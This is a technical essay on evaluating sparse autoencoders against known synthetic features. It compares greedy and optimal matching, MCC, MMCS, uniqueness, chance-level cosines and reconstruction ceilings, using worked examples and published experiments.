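Computing requirements rarely decide which matching method to use on synthetic data. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the size of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, computing the cosines takes about 52 billion multiplications. Finding the nearest latents adds 67 million comparisons, and sorting the cosines adds 1.7 billion. Optimal matching could take 275 billion steps, though it usually needs far fewer. It also needs the whole grid of cosines in memory, about half a gigabyte at eight bytes per cell. Running it once per trained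 SAE is acceptable, but running it at every training step is not. Matching above a threshold t adds little computation when t is high, because very few cells pass.

### What greedy matching guarantees

Best-pair greedy matching reaches at least half of the optimal total, as long as no cosine is negative. For each pair in the optimal matching, the greedy procedure either chose the same pair or had already used its latent or its feature in a pair with a cosine at least as high. Each greedy pair can block at most two optimal pairs, one through its latent and one through its feature, so the optimal total is at most twice the greedy total.

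In the example, the greedy total is 0.80 and the optimal total is 1.35, a ratio of 0.59. The ratio drops to 0.51, close to one half, if latent 1 has cosines of 0.71 and 0.70 with f₁ and f₂, and latent 2 has cosines of 0.70 and 0. The guarantee doesn't hold if cosines can be negative. If latent 2 had a cosine of −0.60 with f₂ in the original grid, the greedy total would be 0.15, a ninth of the optimal 1.35.

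Index-order matching has no such guarantee, even when every cosine is positive, and there is no good reason to use it. Suppose the first latent is dead and has cosines of 0.10 and 0 with f₁ and f₂, while the second is nearly perfect and has cosines of 0.99 and 0.05. The dead latent is matched to f₁, which leaves f₂ for the second latent. The total is 0.15, although 0.99 was possible.

The half guarantee applies to total cosine similarity, but many recovery claims count the features above a threshold. In the example, at a threshold of 0.72, greedy matching counts one recovered feature and optimal matching counts none, because optimal matching excludes the pair with cosine 0.75 to raise the total. At 0.60, greedy matching counts one and optimal matching counts two, so neither is always stricter. The gap can also grow with the size of the SAE. A thousand copies of this grid in mutually perpendicular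 subspaces would give 1,000 recoveries under greedy matching at 0.72 and none under optimal matching.

A stricter threshold doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose latent 1 has cos 0.95 with feature A and 0.31 with feature B, while latent 2 has 0.90 with A and 0 with B. Optimal matching pairs latent 2 with A and latent 1 with B, because 0.90 + 0.31 is greater than 0.95 + 0. At a threshold of 0.95 it therefore counts no recovered features, even though latent 1 meets the threshold for A. This could happen in practice, since it only requires a slightly worse duplicate latent for one feature and no latent for another. An experimenter who wants a count should maximise the number of pairs that meet the threshold, because optimal matching maximises total cosine similarity instead.

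When features are perpendicular, the squares of a latent's cosines with them sum to at most 1, so no latent can have a cosine above 0.71 with two features. If the threshold for recovery is above 0.71, each latent can therefore match at most one feature. Nearest-latent counting, best-pair greedy matching and exact matching then all give the same number of recovered features.

One latent can match two features if the features overlap enough. If two features have a cosine of c with each other, a latent halfway between them has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with both. It can pass for both features at a threshold of 0.8 if c is at least 0.28, at 0.9 if c is at least 0.62, and at 0.95 if c is at least about 0.81. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, a feature's nearest neighbour typically has a cosine of about 0.35, so double counting at 0.8 is possible in principle. Plascencia used 256 random features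 in 64 dimensions, where even the closest pair should have a cosine far below 0.81, so counting the features with a latent above 0.95 would also have shown that none of 200 runs recovered all the features.

### Coverage and purity

The two nearest-neighbour rules measure different things. The average over features measures coverage, meaning how closely the nearest latent approximates each feature. Surplus latents cannot lower it. The average over latents measures purity, meaning how closely each latent approximates its nearest feature, and features the SAE has missed cannot lower it.

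The invented heatmap in the previous section, with six latents and four features, has a coverage of 0.92 and a purity of 0.79. Coverage is high because every feature has a fairly close latent, and the unrelated latent 6 has no effect on it. Latent 6 does lower purity, but the duplicate latent for f₂ is not penalized for being a duplicate, so an SAE whose latents all point along f₂ would have a purity of 1 and a coverage of only 0.25.

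In code, the two differ only in the axis along which the program takes the maximum. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, compared an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768, and pointed out that the measure isn't symmetric: one direction gives 1,536 maxima and the other gives 768. Checking the length of the output therefore catches a swapped axis, unless the similarity matrix is square. With 3,200 latents and 3,200 features, for example, both axes give 3,200 maxima.

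In a forum exchange about end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve a language model's output instead of its activations at one layer, a reader of the published code noted that swapping the two dictionaries in the similarity measure changed the result. In the reader's example, one dictionary had two vectors pointing the same way, +1 and +1, and the other had two opposite vectors, +1 and −1. Each vector in the first dictionary has a best cosine of 1 with the vectors in the second, so the average is 1. In the other direction, the best cosine is 1 for +1 but −1 for −1, so the average is 0.

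One of the code's authors replied that reusing a vector isn't obviously wrong when the aim is one number for the similarity of two dictionaries. That is a fair defence when measuring coverage, because whether a feature appears anywhere in the dictionary doesn't depend on whether another feature matches the same latent. Reuse does matter when testing whether the SAE has separated the features, because a single hedged latent can have a fairly high cosine similarity with two of them.

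The reader also reran the comparison with optimal matching and got results in the same direction, but used only the first 10,000 of about 40,000 latents to save time. If an experimenter keeps a random quarter of both dictionaries, a latent's true partner is missing three times out of four, and the score falls for reasons unrelated to training. Sampling one dictionary and searching all of the other is safer, which is possible with nearest-neighbour rules but not with a full one-to-one matching.

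### MCC and uniqueness

Most recent papers that score one-to-one matches use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to compare SAE encoders with slower methods of working out which features are present. They paired latents and features with the Hungarian algorithm, or with a greedy approximation when there were more of one than the other. The approximation is unnecessary because optimal matching also works with unequal numbers, leaving the surplus latents or features unpaired.

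Their formula averages absolute Pearson correlations, and they applied it both to the latents' activations across inputs and to the dictionary vectors. Readers therefore need to check which of these an MCC was computed from, because only the dictionary vectors give a comparison of directions. Pearson correlation differs from cosine similarity because it first subtracts each vector's average entry. For f₁ = (1, 0, 0) and f₄ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the four-feature example, the cosine is 0.6 and the correlation is 0.28. For random directions in hundreds of dimensions, the average entry is close to zero and the two measures nearly coincide, but O'Neill and colleagues ran most of their synthetic experiments in eight dimensions.

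Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that SAEs should learn the same features in every run, took the measure from independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals. They defined it with cosines, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adopted their version for the benchmark:

MCC = (1/min(M, N)) Σ |cos(dⱼ, fᵢ)|, summed over the optimally matched pairs

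The benchmark also has a measure of duplication. For each latent j, let i*(j) be the feature with the highest absolute cosine. Then

uniqueness = (number of different features among i*(1), …, i*(M)) / M

In the example with two latents, MCC is 0.675 and uniqueness is 0.5, because both latents are nearest to f₁.

MCC divides by the smaller of M and N, which matters whenever the two differ. Suppose that 4,096 latents perfectly match 4,096 of the benchmark's 16,384 features. The sum and the denominator are both 4,096, so MCC is 1.0, although 12,288 features, three quarters of the total, have no latent. The documentation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describes a score of 1 as "perfect recovery of all features", which is wrong for the 4,096 latents it recommends on the same page. MMCS for the same SAE would be only about 0.35, since most features would have only chance overlap with their nearest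 latent.

One argument for dividing by the smaller count is that it measures how well the SAE uses the latents it has, whereas dividing by N would cap the score of an SAE with 4,096 latents at 0.25. But the score then needs to be reported with M and N. Song and colleagues report an MCC of 0.75 for SAEs with 80 latents on data with 800 features. Averaged over all 800 features, with zero for those without a latent, the score is 0.075.

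MCC averages only over matched pairs, so it also leaves out surplus latents when the SAE has more latents than the data has features. Song and colleagues also trained SAEs with 160 latents on 80 features and found an MCC of 0.95. That average excludes half of the latents, which could point in any direction. Dividing the total similarity of the matched pairs by the number of features, and separately by the number of latents, gives a score for each without any further matching.

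The formula allows an MCC of 1.0, but training may not be able to reach it. An experimenter working with the benchmark reported on a forum that a decoder with 4,096 latents, trained with the true firings as input, reached an MCC of only about 0.87. A narrow decoder hedges, mixing parts of other features into its latents, even when it is given the true firings.

Uniqueness has no minimum cosine, so a latent that resembles no feature is still matched to its nearest one, and often no other latent is matched to that feature. If 4,096 random latents each landed on one of 16,384 features with equal probability, they would hit about 3,600 different ones, for a uniqueness of 0.88. One of the five architectures that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained scored 0.83, less than random directions would. Uniqueness is therefore good evidence of duplicates when it is low, but only weak evidence of recovery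 when it is high. It also cannot exceed N/M when M is larger than N, so even a perfect SAE with spare latents scores below 1.

### Signed and unsigned cosine

MCC ignores the sign of each cosine, so a latent pointing opposite to a feature gets the same score as one pointing along it. Whether that makes sense depends on how the experimenter generates the data.

O'Neill and colleagues and Song and colleagues both draw feature strengths from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the strengths are negative as often as positive. Replacing f with −f gives data with the same distribution, so no method could tell which one the experimenter used, and it is correct to ignore the sign. Most SAE tests, including those by Conjecture, Plascencia, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, use only non-negative strengths. The sign then matters, because the latents cannot subtract their directions.

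Signed data cause a further problem for a ReLU SAE, which needs two latents per feature, one along f and one along −f. In their main comparison, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16 latents on 16 signed features. The L1 SAEs, which use ReLU, scored 0.63 and the TopK SAEs scored 0.97. The TopK encoder in the paper's proof can output negative values. If the trained TopK encoders could too, part of the gap may arise because the ReLU SAEs had too few latents, not because TopK is better at finding features.

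With the unsigned cosine, one latent can also count as a match for two opposite features. In the earlier example of two features with directions +1 and −1, a latent along +1 has cosines of 1 and −1. Unsigned MMCS uses their absolute values, so it is 1, the score for perfect recovery, although the SAE has no latent for the second feature. Signed MMCS averages the two cosines to 0. One-to-one matching doesn't prevent the error if the SAE has two latents along +1, because unsigned MCC pairs one with each feature and is again 1.0.

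Random directions in many dimensions are unlikely to be exact opposites, and opposite latents seem rare in practice too. In a TopK SAE with about 256,000 latents, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, a researcher found only 286 latents whose cosine similarity with some other latent was below −0.9. Small toy models are more likely to have opposite pairs, because pairing features this way is an efficient way to fit them into few dimensions.

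For data with non-negative strengths, the signed cosine is the better default. To compare MCC with published numbers, an experimenter can compute both versions from the same grid. If the unsigned score is clearly higher, some matched latents point in the opposite direction to their features. A signed optimal matching may include pairs with negative cosines, because it has to pair every member of the smaller set. Setting negative cosines to zero before matching avoids this and restores greedy matching's guarantee.

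### How much the choice matters

Arguably, the choice between one-to-one matching and nearest neighbours rarely changes a conclusion. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, each with 32,768 latents and trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. For every latent in one SAE, they computed its cosine with its partner under the optimal one-to-one matching and with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. The two cosines were equal for the vast majority of latents. Where the nearest neighbour was closer, it was matched to a different latent. The average cosines differed only slightly, and they moved together when Paulo and Belrose changed the number of latents, the number active at once and the length of training.

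Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, and the figure was essentially the same with nearest neighbours instead. Requiring both matchings to agree is a useful filter when comparing two SAEs, since the average cosine was 0.72 for latents whose matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest. The requirement does not carry over directly to a test with known features, because a true feature has no encoder direction of its own, and the good encoder for f₁ in the four-feature example has a cosine of only 0.8 with f₁.

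The procedures must agree when every feature has a different nearest latent. No one-to-one matching can give a feature a higher cosine than its nearest latent does, so pairing each feature with its nearest latent is then an optimal one-to-one matching, and MMCS equals MCC apart from the treatment of signs. Best-pair greedy matching finds the same pairs. Before it could assign a feature's nearest latent to another feature, it would reach that other feature's own nearest latent, which has a higher cosine and is still free.

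The experimenter can therefore list each feature's nearest latent and count the distinct latents. If there are N, the matching algorithm is unnecessary. If there are fewer, the repeated entries show which latents are nearest to several features. The gap between MMCS and the optimal average is a poor substitute for this list because it can be small even when features share a nearest latent. In the example, both features share one, but MMCS is 0.70 and the optimal average is 0.675.

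The agreement that Paulo and Belrose found is expected for two SAEs of equal width trained on the same data. If both SAEs learned a feature, each tends to have one close latent for it, so latents don't compete for the same partner. If only one did, the choice of partner matters little because every candidate is a poor match. Tests with known features often don't meet these conditions.

One-to-one matching fails most clearly when a latent in a smaller SAE splits into several in a larger one. Bussmann and Leask found that 879 of the 1,536 latents in their larger SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some latent in the smaller one. The smaller SAE has only 768 latents, so a one-to-one matching must leave at least 111 of those 879 unmatched. Bussmann and Leask instead treat each latent above 0.7 as a child of the latent it resembles and allow a parent to have several children. For example,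 one of the smaller SAE's latents responded to weekdays in general, and a much larger SAE had separate latents for individual days. A one-to-one matching would pair at most one of these with the weekday latent and leave the others unmatched, although all of them split from it.

Hedging causes the reverse kind of competition, where several features are near one latent, as in this section's running example. It can also make the pairing arbitrary without changing the average. In the earlier example of an SAE with two latents for the features pet, cat and dog, one latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both pet and cat, and the other has 0.71 with both pet and dog. Three matchings reach the same total of 1.41, and each leaves a different feature unmatched. MCC is 0.71 in all three, but which feature is listed as "missed" would depend on how the software breaks ties.

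Weak alignment also makes pairings unstable, because several latents can be almost equally close to the same feature. In Plascencia's runs, the typical feature's best cosine was between about 0.5 and 0.7, which is low enough for this to happen. A small change in training can then rearrange many pairs, and a greedy procedure may assign one feature a latent for which another feature has no good substitute. Scores in this range also need to be compared with chance. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, still uses MMCS but calibrates it against random dictionaries. For TopK SAEs on a small network trained on modular arithmetic, the final score between runs was 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level, which puts the random level at about 0.30.

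## Turning matched cosines into a recovery score

The experimenter has to combine the cosines between each true feature and its nearest or matched latent into a score. The choice of summary can reverse the ranking of two SAEs. Any score should also be compared with the score random latents would get on the same data and the best score an SAE of the same width could get.

### Summaries of the list

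Take three invented SAEs, each tested on ten features:

| SAE | Cosines | Mean | Median | Share at 0.90 or above | Share at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | five at 1.00, five at 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| B | ten at 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0% | 0% |
| C | four at 0.94, six at 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 40% | 0% |

MMCS and MCC report the mean, which is the same for all three. The mean can be converted to a share of recovered features only if every feature is either recovered perfectly or missed completely. If a share r of the features have a cosine of 1 and the rest have a chance-level cosine c₀, the mean is r + (1 − r)c₀, so r = (mean − c₀)/(1 − c₀). With c₀ = 0.40, this formula gives 50% both for SAE A, where that is correct, and for SAE B, which recovered no features.

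The median describes only the middle feature. An SAE that recovers 45% of the features perfectly and misses the rest has a median near chance, while one that recovers 55% perfectly has a median of 1. The share of features above a threshold is easier to interpret, but it depends on the threshold chosen. SAE C's share drops from 40% to zero between two commonly used thresholds.

Reporting the full distribution avoids these problems. The simplest way is to plot the cosines sorted from highest to lowest, with a horizontal line at the chance level. Readers can then find the median or the share above any threshold, and see whether the cosines form two groups, as in SAE A, or cluster in the middle, as in SAE B.

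All of these summaries give a rare feature the same weight as a common one. Suppose 10 features each fire on 10% of samples and 90 features each fire on 0.1%, and an SAE recovers only the common ones. It has found 10% of the features, but those features account for 92% of all firings. Reporting the score separately for each range of firing frequency, with the number of features in each, shows both facts. This matters because SAEs tend to find frequent features first, as Korznikov and colleagues observed.

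### What a threshold allows

A threshold of c lets a latent have up to 1 − c² of its squared length outside the true direction.

| Cosine | Angle | Squared length outside the feature | Distance between latent and feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 36% | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 19% | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 2% | 0.14 |

The cosine scale makes these thresholds look closer together than they are. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts the permitted error by almost three quarters, and raising it again to 0.99 cuts the remaining error by four fifths.

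Research on dictionary learning before SAEs often used the strictest of these values. *ℓ1-K-SVD* (2014) counts a feature as recovered if some learned direction has an absolute cosine above 0.99 with it. It calls the share of features recovered the "atom detection rate" (an atom is a dictionary direction). *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (2015) uses 0.95. SAE papers have settled on lower thresholds, between 0.8 and 0.95, perhaps partly because the older tests were easier. The *ℓ1-K-SVD* experiments, for instance, gave each algorithm the true sparsity of the data.

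A strict threshold can make a small error look like a complete failure. In one experiment in *Dictionary learning* (2018), almost all the features that the algorithm missed at a threshold of 0.99 still had a cosine above 0.98. In squared length, those cosines correspond to errors of 2% and 4%. In another setting, the number of recovered features rose and fell during training because the worst directions had average cosines very close to 0.99. The count made training look unstable, but a plot of the sorted errors showed that the changes were small.

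*Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* (2017) reports results at two thresholds. It counts features above 0.99 as recovered and those above 0.90 as potentially recoverable with more samples or iterations. Adding a second threshold takes little effort and is better than using only one, but the assumption that a feature at 0.90 will eventually reach 0.99 needs to be tested separately. That assumption fails in one of Plascencia's experiments, described below.

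### The chance level

The more latents an SAE has, the closer its best match to any given feature will be by chance. The number of dimensions affects this chance similarity even more. Both effects follow from the distribution of the cosine between random directions.

Fix a feature and draw a latent uniformly from all directions in d dimensions. According to Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, the angle θ between them has a density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). The reason is geometric: the directions at angle θ from the feature form a sphere of radius sin θ, whose surface has d − 2 dimensions. To get the density of the cosine, set x = cos θ. Then sin θ = √(1 − x²), and a small step dx covers an angle of dx/√(1 − x²), which lowers the exponent by one:

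density of x ∝ (√(1 − x²))^(d−3) = (1 − x²)^((d−3)/2)

In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. In 64 dimensions the exponent is 30.5, so a cosine near 0.5 is about 6,500 times less likely than one near 0.

Now draw M latents independently. Let T(x) be the probability that one random cosine exceeds x. All M cosines stay below x with probability (1 − T(x))^M, and the median best cosine is the x at which this equals one half:

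T(x) = 1 − 2^(−1/M) ≈ 0.69/M

With unsigned cosines, a latent whose cosine is below −x also passes, so the condition becomes T(x) ≈ 0.35/M. Statistical software can solve either equation, because the squared cosine between random directions follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2. In high dimensions, x is close to z/√d, where z is the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability T(x).

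With 256 latents and signed cosines, T is 0.69/256 = 0.0027 and z is 2.78. In 64 dimensions, the approximation gives 2.78/8 = 0.35, close to the exact value of 0.34. With 128 latents and unsigned cosines, T is also 0.0027, because each latent can pass with either a positive or a negative cosine. In 8 dimensions, the approximation gives 0.98 but the exact value is 0.83, so small toy models need the exact calculation.

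| Experiment | Latents | Dimensions | Cosine | Median best cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | signed | 0.19 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | signed | 0.34 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 4,096 | 768 | unsigned | 0.14 |
| Bal | 128 | 8 | unsigned | 0.83 |

These values hold for any arrangement of features because the random latents favour no direction. They do depend on whether each feature is matched to a latent or each latent to a feature. On the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, MCC pairs each of 4,096 latents with one of 16,384 features. Each latent therefore has four times as many candidates as each feature would have, and the score expected by chance is just under 0.15. The formula agrees with the benchmark's own measure of overlap, an average absolute cosine of about 0.15 between each feature and its nearest other feature.

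Chance levels also help interpret a distribution with two peaks. A researcher compared two SAEs trained on 128-dimensional activations from a small language model, one with 1,024 latents and one with 8,192. The best cosines of the smaller SAE's latents with those of the larger clustered near 1 and near 0.3. The formula gives a chance level of 0.33 for 8,192 random directions in 128 dimensions, and the researcher found that the values below 0.5 were distributed almost exactly like those of random vectors. There was therefore no evidence that the latents in the lower group were related to any in the larger SAE.

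An SAE can beat random directions without separating any features, so a score above chance is weaker evidence than a score at chance. Suppose each latent copied one training sample in which eight features were active at similar strength. Its cosine with each of those features would be about 1/√8 = 0.35. If there were 256 such latents and each feature fired on one sample in 32, each feature would appear in about eight latents, and its best cosine among them would be roughly 0.5 or slightly higher. Random latents in 64 dimensions reach only 0.34.

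### Eight dimensions: Bal's toy study

The chance level matters most in Bal's study, where the true features come from a small trained network instead of a random draw. The network compresses 32 inputs into 8 hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. Each input is zero 95% of the time and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The training loss gives each input 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The network drops the 10 least important inputs and represents each of the other 22 with its own direction in the hidden space.

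Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the hidden activations, using three seeds per setting. A feature counted as recovered if at least one latent had an unsigned cosine of 0.90 or higher with it, and the same latent could count for more than one feature. The score is the share of the 22 represented features that were recovered.

| SAE | Setting | L0 | Reconstruction loss | Share recovered | Features out of 22 |
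|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 ± 0.06 | 3.3 |
| L1 | λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 ± 0.10 | 5.1 |
| L1 | λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 ± 0.07 | 5.9 |
| L1 | λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 16.9 |
| TopK | k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 2.4 |
| TopK | k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 ± 0.07 | 5.1 |
| TopK | k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 ± 0.13 | 11.7 |
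| TopK | k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 22 |
| Random latents | calculated | – | – | 0.11 | 2.5 |

The last row comes from the cosine density above, not from Bal's results. A random direction in 8 dimensions has an unsigned cosine of at least 0.90 with a given feature about once in 1,060 draws, so 128 random directions include at least one match for 11.4% of features. The TopK SAE with k = 13 therefore scored no better than random latents would. Its variation between seeds is also consistent with chance, since the score for random latents tested on 22 features would vary by about ±0.07. The L1 SAE with λ = 0.003 also scored within that range. The TopK SAE with k = 4 recovered every feature in every seed, which chance cannot explain.

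The k = 13 SAE has the lowest reconstruction loss in the table, so its latents aren't random. But its pass rate is at chance, which means the count cannot distinguish them from random ones. This is partly because of the threshold. With the same 128 random latents, 71% of features would pass at 0.80, 11% at 0.90 and 1% at 0.95. In 8 dimensions, a threshold of 0.80 would have made nearly every SAE look good. The k = 13 figure is also fragile, because a later rerun by Bal gave a much higher one.

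Bal attributes the decline at high L0 to interference between latents that fire together. This is plausible because the 22 features each fire 5% of the time, so an average input contains only 1.1 of them. A TopK SAE with k = 13 can use about twelve times that many latents, and one with k = 4 can use about 3.6 times as many.

### Sixty-four dimensions: Plascencia's 3,500 runs

In Plascencia's experiments, a random latent almost never has a cosine of even 0.80 with a feature, so chance matches are a minor concern. The experiments do show how much the summaries can differ on the same runs.

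The experiment follows a specification in a research agenda by Lionel Levine for studying when an SAE recovers nested features and when it merges them. The data have 256 random features in 64 dimensions. Each feature normally fires on one sample in 32, with a magnitude between 1 and 2, so about eight are active at once. The features form 128 pairs, and in a fraction γ of the pairs, one feature can fire only when the other does. The SAEs are plain L1 models with ReLU activations and unit-length decoder directions. Their loss uses half the squared error, so λ here corresponds to 2λ in the earlier formula.

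The full grid combines 11 values of γ, 5 of λ and 3 dictionary sizes, which makes 165 cells with 20 initialisations each. Plascencia ran ten of these cells exactly as specified, for 200,000 updates, each computed from all 262,144 training samples. A run counts as a full recovery only if each of the 256 features has its own latent with a signed cosine of at least 0.95. None of the 200 runs achieved this, and across them 215 features out of a possible 51,200 (0.42%) had such a latent.

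| γ | λ | Latents | Own latent at 0.95 | Any latent at 0.90 | Median best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 256 | 0.1% | 3.8% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 256 | 0.1% | 6.0% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.5% | 9.0% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.58 |
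| 0.8 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 3.6% | 13.4% | 0.71 |

The best cell with 256 latents has γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.003. A paper could accurately say that those 20 runs recovered 0.5% of the features (about one per run), that they recovered 9%, or that their median cosine was 0.73. The median cosine makes the result sound like a partial success.

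The choice of summary also changes which settings look better. At γ = 0.5 with 256 latents, the median is slightly higher for λ = 0.01 than for λ = 0.001, but 6% of features pass 0.90 at λ = 0.001 and none do at λ = 0.01. The lower penalty puts some features close to a latent but leaves more of them far away. Similarly, the 512-latent SAEs have a lower median than the best 256-latent ones but seven times as many features with their own latent at 0.95.

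Doubling the dictionary at the same γ and λ raised the median from 0.57 to 0.71. Nearly all of this gain must come from training, because the extra lucky matches from having more latents raise the score of random directions only from 0.34 to 0.37. Eight of the ten cells have medians between 0.47 and 0.59. These are well above the score of random directions but close to the rough estimate for latents that copy training samples, so they are weak evidence that those SAEs had begun to separate the features.

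Plascencia also found no merges, but the test for a merge is much stricter than the test for a recovery. A merged latent must lie within a distance of 0.05 of some positive combination of two features, which leaves at most 0.25% of its squared length outside their plane. A recovered latent may have 9.75% of its squared length outside its feature. A latent that mixed two features and had 1% of its squared length elsewhere would count as neither, so some latents could be mixed even though no merges were found. Plascencia calls the outcome diffuse, meaning that the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly but most latents aligned with no single feature.

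Two checks on the best 256-latent cell rule out simple explanations:

- **Too little training.** Plascencia continued the 20 runs to 400,000 updates. The median went from 0.727 to 0.729, and the number of features above 0.90 stayed at about 23. These are the features that *Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* would call potentially recoverable with more iterations, and doubling the iterations did nothing for them.
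- **An unusual optimiser.** SAE training normally uses small random batches. With batches of 4,096 samples and the same starting weights, the median reached 0.739 after about 60,000 steps and then stayed flat. The number of features above 0.95 fell from about one per run to one in every four runs, so the median and the count moved in opposite directions. Plascencia regards the two medians as statistically indistinguishable.

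Training with small batches was about 64 times faster, which made it practical to run the whole grid. Another 3,300 runs took 29.5 GPU-hours and produced no full recoveries and no merges. A third of these runs had only 128 latents for 256 features, so they could not have achieved full recovery. In the best cell of the grid, which had 512 latents and no nesting, 4.6% of features had their own latent at a cosine threshold of 0.95. With every pair nested, the best cell reached 4.5%.

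Nesting thus appears to make little difference, but the design cannot isolate its effect because increasing γ makes features rarer as well as more dependent. Each nested child fires on one sample in 1,024, or about 256 times in the training set, while each of the other features fires on one in 32, or about 8,192 times. The scores in the table pool the two groups. Splitting them by frequency would show whether the rare features do worse.

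All the runs also use the same random draw of the 256 directions and the same type of SAE. Crowding alone is unlikely to explain the failure, because Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of equally frequent features under more interference, though at a threshold of 0.8. The number of active latents is a more likely contributor. In Plascencia's best 256-latent cell, an average input contained six features but activated about 115 latents. That count includes even the weakest activations, but it fits the trend in Bal's table, where recovery fell as L0 rose above the true value.

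### The ceiling for a narrow SAE

An SAE's MCC is also limited in practice when it has fewer latents than the data has features. A decoder made only of true feature directions would have a perfect MCC, but training is unlikely to produce one because it doesn't minimize reconstruction error.

An example shows why. Suppose a parent feature has a latent and its four children do not. At most one child fires at a time, each on 25% of the parent's appearances and with the parent's strength. Give the SAE a perfect encoder, so that the parent's latent fires exactly when the parent does. The decoder direction with the lowest squared error is then the average difference between samples with the parent and samples without it:

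d = f_parent + 0.25(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄)

If the five features are perpendicular, the length of d is √(1 + 4 × 0.0625) = 1.118, and its cosine with the parent is 1/1.118 = 0.89. This is below a threshold of 0.90, so the latent doesn't count as a match even though its encoder makes no mistakes.

The same effect explains why the benchmark decoder trained on the true firings reached an MCC of only about 0.87. David Chanin reported that figure in the comments on his forum post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, and doubted that any SAE of that width could do better without a new kind of reconstruction loss. The figure is therefore a practical ceiling for SAEs that minimise squared error, though not a mathematical maximum.

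The ceiling changes how we should interpret the published scores. The best SAE in the original benchmark paper had an MCC of 0.78. Chanin then let Anthropic's Claude run experiments in a loop, and the resulting SAE reached 0.84, which is 0.16 below the maximum of 1 but only 0.03 below the measured ceiling of 0.87. On a scale where chance (0.15) is 0% and the ceiling is 100%, the two SAEs score 88% and 96%. Chanin suspects that part of the improvement is specific to this dataset, because the loop optimised the benchmark score directly.

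Other experimenters can run the same check without training an encoder:

1. Choose M of the N true features, for example the most frequent ones.
2. Use their true magnitudes as the latent activations.
3. Find the decoder directions and offset that minimise squared error, which is an ordinary linear regression.
4. Score those directions with the same code as the trained SAE.

The result depends on the choice in step 1, so that choice belongs in the write-up. If every SAE in a comparison has the same width and data, the chance level and the ceiling are the same for all of them and don't affect the ranking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses MCC in this relative way, to check whether metrics that are easier to compute track the true quality of SAEs.

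A narrow SAE can raise its MMCS, even to the ceiling, by mixing features instead of recovering them individually. As calculated earlier, 4,096 latents that each match one of the benchmark's features perfectly have an MMCS of only about 0.35. If each latent instead points along the sum of a separate group of four perpendicular features, it has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, and MMCS rises to 0.5. No SAE of this size can score higher when the features are perpendicular, because MMCS then cannot exceed √(M/N), which is 0.5 here.

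Korznikov and colleagues report an MMCS of 0.825 on this benchmark for a TopK SAE with k = 100, and 0.375 for a Matryoshka SAE with the same k. The first score is far above what 4,096 latents could average over 16,384 nearly perpendicular features. Either the SAE must have been wider, the set of features smaller, or the average taken over latents instead of features, and the score would mean something different in each case.

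## What variance explained adds and where it misleads

Recovery scores compare only directions. Variance explained compares the SAE's output with its input, so it tests the encoder and decoder together. It doesn't require knowing the true features, so researchers also use it on language models, often to rank SAEs. On synthetic data, where the true features are known, experimenters often find that an SAE reconstructs its input well without recovering them.

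### The formula and the mean

With x̄ for the mean activation and E for the average over inputs,

variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

The denominator is the error of a model that ignores its input and always outputs the mean. An SAE that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 1, and one that only matches the mean scores 0. An SAE that does worse than the mean has a negative score. Korznikov and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but one of their control SAEs scored −0.017 on a language model.

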